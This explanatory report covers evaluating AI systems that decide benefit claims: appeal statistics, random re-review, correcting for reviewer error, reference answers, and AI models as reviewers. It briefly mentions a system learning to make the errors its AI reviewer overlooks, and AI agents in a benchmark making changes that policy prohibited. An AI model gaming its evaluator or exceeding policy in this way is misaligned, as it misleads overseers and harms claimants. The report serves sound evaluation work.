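A system that decides every constructed test case correctly may still make mistakes on an agency's real claims, where the evidence is messier and no correct answer was set in advance. Agencies usually have appeal results for real claims, but these can mislead even in a simple comparison. Suppose human adjudicators and an AI system each deny 10,000 claims, and 10 per cent of the denials in each group are wrong. Claimants appeal 30 per cent of the wrong denials in both groups. They appeal 5 per cent of the correct human denials but 10 per cent of the correct AI denials, perhaps because they trust a computer less. Reviewers reverse 80 per cent of the wrong denials that are appealed and 20 per cent of the correct ones.

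| | Human adjudicators | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials appealed | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Correct denials appealed | 450 of 9,000 | 900 of 9,000 |
| Wrong denials reversed | 240 | 240 |
| Correct denials reversed | 90 | 180 |
| Reversals per appeal | 330 of 750 (44%) | 420 of 1,200 (35%) |
| Reversals per denial | 3.3% | 4.2% |

A vendor could cite reversals per appeal as proof that the AI is more accurate, and a critic could cite reversals per denial as proof that it is less accurate. Both would be wrong, even with correct arithmetic, because the two groups are equally accurate. Most of the 450 extra appeals against correct AI denials fail, which lowers the AI's reversals per appeal, but 90 succeed, which raises its reversals per denial.

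If *w* is the share of denials that are wrong, *a* the share appealed and *r* the share of appeals that succeed, with separate values for wrong and correct denials, then:

Reversals per denial = *w* × *a*(wrong) × *r*(wrong) + (1 − *w*) × *a*(correct) × *r*(correct)

The agency knows the total on the left and the overall appeal rate, but none of the five quantities on the right, so it cannot work out *w*. The worst-case bounds used above for Medicare Advantage would put the share of wrong AI denials between 4 and 92 per cent.

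### Drawing and reading the files

The evaluator draws a random sample of grants and denials from all human and AI decisions, so a claimant's willingness to appeal doesn't affect which errors the evaluator finds. The same reviewers answer the same question about human and AI decisions. At least two of them judge each file separately, using the evidence that was available when the decision was made and without knowing whether a human or the AI made it. The AI will still look better than it is if the agency sends it the easier claims, which the agency can prevent by assigning claims at random.

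Reviewers should not see the original outcome either, because it could sway them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. The style of a denial letter could also reveal its author. Reviewers can avoid both problems by deciding from the file alone whether a grant, a denial or either would be defensible. The original decision counts as an error if it is not one they found defensible.

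Medical studies vary in how well they protect their reviewers from the AI's influence. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures*, the expert panel never saw the AI's output. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of blood clots in the lungs, researchers accepted any diagnosis on which the AI and the radiology report agreed. Doctors reviewed only the disagreements, and they could see the AI's output.

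Reviewing only disagreements misses every case where the AI and the human make the same mistake. Suppose they agree on 900 of 1,000 claims and are both wrong on 50 of those, and each is wrong on half of the other 100. Each is then wrong on 10 per cent of the claims, but a study that counted every agreement as correct would report 5 per cent. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend also reviewing a random sample of agreements.

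An evaluator can safely include extra appealed cases, for example to study why claimants complain, if each file is weighted by the number of decisions it represents. In the example above, claimants appealed 1,200 of the AI's denials and did not appeal the other 8,800. Suppose the evaluator draws 400 files from each group and the reviewers make no mistakes.

| AI denials | Total | Drawn | Weight | Wrong in the sample | Wrong denials represented |
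|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 1,200 | 400 | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| Not appealed | 8,800 | 400 | 22 | About 32 | About 700 |

Without weights, the 132 wrong denials in the sample would put the error rate for all denials at 16.5 per cent. Weighting gives the correct estimate of 1,000 wrong denials out of 10,000. Because the draw was uneven, the estimate from these 800 files is only about as precise as one from 600 files drawn evenly.

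### Correcting for the reviewers' mistakes

Real reviewers do make mistakes. If those in the random re-review are as accurate as the appeal reviewers, they will call 80 per cent of wrong denials wrong, and 20 per cent of correct ones too. When 10 per cent of denials are wrong, the reviewers will report 26 per cent:

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.26

Of those 26 points, 18 come from correct denials. If *s* is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch and *f* is their false alarm rate, the evaluator can recover the true rate by inverting the formula:

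True error rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for correcting the same bias in the scores that AI models give to other models' answers.

The correction removes the bias but doesn't recover the information lost through reviewers' errors. Suppose that 10 per cent of human denials and 15 per cent of AI denials are wrong. The reviewers will report 26 and 29 per cent, a gap of only three points. To detect that gap by the standard of reliability used for the Home Office pilots, the evaluator needs about 3,500 files per group, compared with about 700 if the reviewers were perfect. The quality office at the Board of Veterans' Appeals checks about 300 drafts a month, so it would need nearly two years to read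 the 7,000 files for both groups.

Using several reviewers reduces the number of files, though not necessarily the amount of reading.

| How a denial comes to be counted as wrong | 10% appears as | 15% appears as | Files needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers | 10% | 15% | 700 |
| One reviewer says so | 26% | 29% | 3,500 |
| Two reviewers both say so | 10% | 13% | 1,800 |
| At least two of three say so | 18% | 22% | 1,600 |

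In the third row, the measured rate matches the true rate of 10 per cent only by coincidence, because the number of wrong denials that the pair miss equals the number of correct ones that they both reject. The last two rows also assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. If a confusing file misleads all of them, extra reviewers help less than the table suggests.

The evaluator has to estimate *s* and *f* from files with trusted answers, so neither is exact. If reviewers wrongly flagged 20 per cent of 250 correct denials, the margin of error on that false alarm rate would be about five points either way. The reported 26 per cent would imply that 17 per cent of denials were wrong if the true false alarm rate were 15 per cent, but only 2 per cent if it were 25 per cent. If the evaluator uses constructed cases for this check, reviewers may look more accurate than they are on the agency's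 files, because constructed cases are usually clearer than real ones.

The correction fails completely if reviewers catch too few errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the formula gives an estimate of zero or below.

Comparing two groups requires less knowledge of the reviewers. If *s* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap the reviewers report is (*s* − *f*) times the true gap, so it has the right sign as long as reviewers reject wrong decisions more often than correct ones. But reviewers may not be equally accurate on human and AI decisions. Suppose that 13 per cent of AI denials and 10 per cent of human denials are wrong, and that reviewers who can read the AI's polished reasons wrongly reject only 15 per cent of its correct denials. They will report error rates of about 23 per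 cent for the AI and 26 per cent for the humans, so the AI will appear more accurate even though it is less accurate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. AI judges graded two language models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, *s* − *f* was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. On these questions, a correction that assumed the same judging accuracy for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The evaluator should therefore measure the reviewers' accuracy separately on human and AI decisions, which requires two sets of trusted answers.

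### Settling a reference answer

An evaluation needs trusted answers to compare the AI's decisions against. Medical researchers also need them when they test AI on images. According to *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, 17 per cent of the 167 datasets used to test eye-imaging systems each had labels from only one grader.

A majority vote is better, but it can still be wrong when most reviewers miss the same thing. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues asked three retina specialists to grade photographs for diabetic eye disease, first separately and then in discussion until they agreed. Separately, each specialist found between 74 and 82 per cent of the moderate or worse cases that the discussion identified, and a majority vote found 88.1 per cent. If two of three reviewers overlook the psychiatrist's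 remark in the warehouse worker's 600-page file, they will outvote the one who saw it, but in a discussion that reviewer can show them the page.

The specialists raised false alarms on only about 1 per cent of the other images. If the false alarm rate were 1 per cent instead of 20 per cent, a true error rate of 10 per cent would appear as 8.9 per cent, and the correction would hardly matter. Benefits reviewers are unlikely to do as well on questions such as whether someone can manage seated work. The false alarm rate is the figure to measure most carefully when errors are rare.

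Discussion can also change the standard. The specialists in Krause and colleagues' study worked out more precise definitions than the grading scale contained, and said afterwards that they had been more exact than everyday practice requires. If a benefits panel did the same with a vague phrase in the regulations, it would in effect be writing a new rule, and it would be unfair to count earlier decisions that broke that rule as errors.

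Another panel might also have reached different answers. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues had two separate panels of three radiologists read about 1,100 chest X-rays to find out how often that happens, for *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021). They measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Finding | Two single readers | Two majority votes | Two panels, if one reader's sighting is enough | Two panels after discussion |
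|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Cloudy area in the lungs | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Readers disagreed about fractures mainly because some missed one, and those who did usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. They disagreed about fluid because they drew the line between normal and abnormal in different places. Discussion helped with fluid, but the panels still often differed. In one case of a suspected collapsed lung, the two panels discussed the same X-ray and came to opposite conclusions.

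In benefits decisions, one reviewer can settle whether a file contains a certain remark by finding the page, as with the fractures. Whether the claimant could work is more like the question about the fluid. Abou Mrad and colleagues similarly distinguish criteria on which disagreement signals a mistake to resolve from criteria on which it may be defensible and worth recording.

Asking a senior expert is quick and always produces an answer, but another expert might give a different one. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. The urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose judgement was used as the reference.

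An evaluator can also keep all the adjudicators' answers when they disagree. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) proposes comparing an AI's diagnoses with the range of expert opinions, because experts often differ more from one another than the AI differs from their consensus. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that disagreement can limit agreement with a single reference answer so much that an expert scores no better than someone who labels at random.

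However, keeping every split would be too forgiving, because a reviewer who missed the psychiatrist's remark could make a wrong denial look defensible. It is better to let reviewers discuss the file and correct oversights first, then record any disagreement that remains.

Even carefully settled answers contain mistakes. For *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, a fact-checker re-examined more than 200 claims that experts had marked as true and an AI judge had called false. In 60 per cent of them, the AI judge had been right or the claim was ambiguous. The sample included only claims on which the experts and the AI judge disagreed, so the experts' labels were probably much more accurate overall.

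### Skill and threshold

Reviewing both grants and denials also lets an evaluator investigate why one adjudicator makes more mistakes than another. As in the threshold model, the cause may be a different threshold or less skill at reading the files. Suppose two examiners each decide 1,000 comparable claims, of which 500 qualify.

| | Examiner A | Examiner B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims granted | 500 | 600 |
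| Wrongful grants | 50 | 170 |
| Wrongful denials | 50 | 70 |

B makes more wrongful grants and more wrongful denials, so B must be worse at reading the files. If B were merely more lenient, B would make more wrongful grants but fewer wrongful denials. Ordering B to be stricter would reduce the wrongful grants but increase the wrongful denials.

The economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found this pattern among radiologists in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2019), which used more than four million potential cases of pneumonia. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often, according to the abstract of Chan's talk *Selection with Skills*. In the economists' model, radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones diagnose more patients to be safe. Differences in skill could explain 39 per cent of the variation in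 diagnoses and, according to SIEPR, nearly 80 per cent of that in missed cases. The model also implies that improving skill would do more good than giving every radiologist the same guidelines.

The same distinction matters when comparing an AI system with people. A high rate of wrongful denials may be easy to fix, because a developer can often make a system more lenient by changing a setting or an instruction. That will not be enough if the system makes both more wrongful denials and more wrongful approvals than human adjudicators do on comparable claims. Researchers can often identify a missed pneumonia because the patient returns with worse symptoms, but a wrongly denied claimant may never return, so the evaluator needs the re-review to count wrongful denials at all.

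### AI models as re-reviewers

Re-reviewing 7,000 files is expensive, but AI models could read them for very little money. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three inexpensive models as graders of 1,000 proofs. When a proof had to satisfy all three models to pass, their combined verdict differed from the human grade on 121 proofs. The models passed 31 per cent and the human graders 34 per cent, so comparing only those rates would have missed most of the disagreement. Under a majority vote, the same models passed about 42 per cent.

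Grayzel then had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, grade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the three models on 18. Its explanations often depended on a judgement call, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it, and a stronger reviewer doesn't settle a dispute about what the standard requires. The models also had a reference solution for every proof, which no reviewer of a disability claim has.

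The wargaming study *Thumb on the scale* found the same kind of hidden disagreement where no correct answer existed. A panel of four AI models used the same dice rolls to re-judge 378 actions that written rules had already decided. The panel changed 40 outcomes, 24 from failure to success and 16 from success to failure, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. An agency whose AI reviewers behaved like this could report a stable grant rate while different claimants received the benefit.

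In the *Thumb on the scale* experiment, agencies could not have relied on disagreement or uncertainty among the AI reviewers to choose which files to send to people and so save money. The spread of the panel members' estimates did not indicate which outcomes the panel had changed, and none of the members reported being unsure in 1,511 rulings.

A consistent AI reviewer can still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), Im studied 2,160 conversations in which AI agents handled airline and retail requests. An AI judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2 per cent of the time, but matched the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2 per cent of conversations. Human annotators confirmed 11 cases in which an agent had made a change that company policy prohibited, such as cancelling a booking the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed at least 10 of these cases,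 and a stronger model passed 6. When Im gave the stronger model the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations the agents had handled correctly.

Adding AI reviewers provides less independent evidence than adding human ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had three AI models and human experts assess comments on scientific papers. Agreement on whether a comment was significant was 0.83 to 0.88 between pairs of models, 0.43 to 0.55 between a model and a human, and 0.44 between two humans. The models may have learned a common standard that the experts do not share, so their unanimity is weak evidence that a decision was wrong.

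Small changes in wording can also alter the result. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of software that writes notes of medical consultations, in which a change to the AI judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. They also cite a test in which eight designs for AI judges could barely distinguish a complete note from one with a fact removed. Such a judge would be a poor choice for checking summaries of asylum interviews, where omissions are the main worry.

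AI reviewers can still save work if people check a random sample of the same files, including files that the AI considered correct. The international network of government AI institutes recommends a check of this kind in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Fiedler tested a way to combine the two sets of results, which held up better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the AI judges were weak:

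Estimate = panel's rate in the sample + *λ* × (AI's rate in all files − AI's rate in the sample)

Suppose an AI reviewer reads 10,000 files and a human panel reads 700 of them. The panel finds errors in 11 per cent of its files. The AI flags 24 per cent of those 700 but 22 per cent of all 10,000, which suggests that the sample contains a slightly higher share of errors than the full set. With *λ* at 0.5, the evaluator subtracts half of that two-point difference, and the estimate falls from 11 to 10 per cent. The evaluator chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible, so it would be close to zero if the AI's verdicts were only weakly correlated with the panel's.

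A developer who uses an AI reviewer's verdicts to improve a system needs a different test to show that the system improved. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that the system may learn to make the errors that the reviewer overlooks, so its score would rise while its decisions got worse.

### A human baseline on the same files

If 10 per cent of an AI system's denials are wrong, an agency still needs to know how often its own staff would have been wrong. Guidance on AI evaluation increasingly calls for a human baseline and details of how the evaluator obtained it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that people and AI systems do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. It proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits its aim of measuring general ability. For a benefits system, the relevant baseline is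 the performance of the trained examiners whose work the AI would do.

The NAAIMES guidance adds that a baseline should be statistically robust. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks evaluators to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, and any differences between their test and the AI's. It also asks evaluators with no human baseline to explain why one would be infeasible or uninformative.

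Examiners who know they are in a study and have an afternoon for each file will probably make fewer mistakes than they do under a quota. The evaluator can avoid this distortion by running the AI on files that examiners decided in their ordinary work, and not acting on the AI's answers. This works only if the examiners decided without the AI's help and the saved file contains everything they relied on, including what they heard in an interview.

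Testing the AI and the examiners on the same files also greatly reduces the number of files reviewers must read. As in the comparison between the risk score and the Wisconsin judges, only the files on which the AI and the examiner disagree affect the difference between their error rates. Suppose the AI is wrong on 15 per cent of files, the examiners on 10 per cent, and both on 5 per cent. They disagree on 15 per cent of files, and the AI is wrong in two-thirds of those disagreements. Reviewers who choose the right side 80 per cent of the time will side against the AI in 60 per cent of the disagreements. About 200 disagreements are enough to distinguish 60 per cent reliably from an even split. The evaluator would need about 1,300 files that both had decided, but reviewers would read only about 200 of them instead of 7,000.

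If the reviewers conclude that the rules permit both outcomes in a disputed file, neither side made an error and the file drops out of the comparison. To estimate either side's error rate on its own, the evaluator still has to review a random sample of the files on which the two sides agreed.

### What appeals are still good for

Appeals can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for. In Michigan, a judge explained in a single decision that the fraud software could not read faxed forms once they had been scanned into another system. An evaluator who reads such a decision can randomly sample claims with faxed forms from the whole caseload to estimate how often the fault changed the outcome.

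They can also warn of a sudden change. The AI system's 420 reversals in the opening example would average 35 a month if spread over a year. Sixty reversals of decisions made in a single month would be hard to attribute to chance. The cause could be a faulty software update or a law firm's advertising campaign that persuaded more people to appeal. A similar rise in reversals of human decisions would suggest an outside cause, and re-reviewing a random sample of that month's files could show whether the AI had made more mistakes. The warning may come late, because the average UK asylum appeal takes more than a year.

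Finally, appeals help an evaluator find wrong decisions to study. In the same example, 25 per cent of the appealed AI denials were wrong, compared with 8 per cent of the others. To collect 100 wrong denials, the evaluator would have to read about 1,000 files drawn at random, 400 appealed files, or 175 files that reviewers had reversed. A developer could use those cases to find and correct the causes of the errors. But claimants did not appeal 700 of the AI's 1,000 wrong denials, and those may have different causes, so the developer should also test any correction on files drawn at random.
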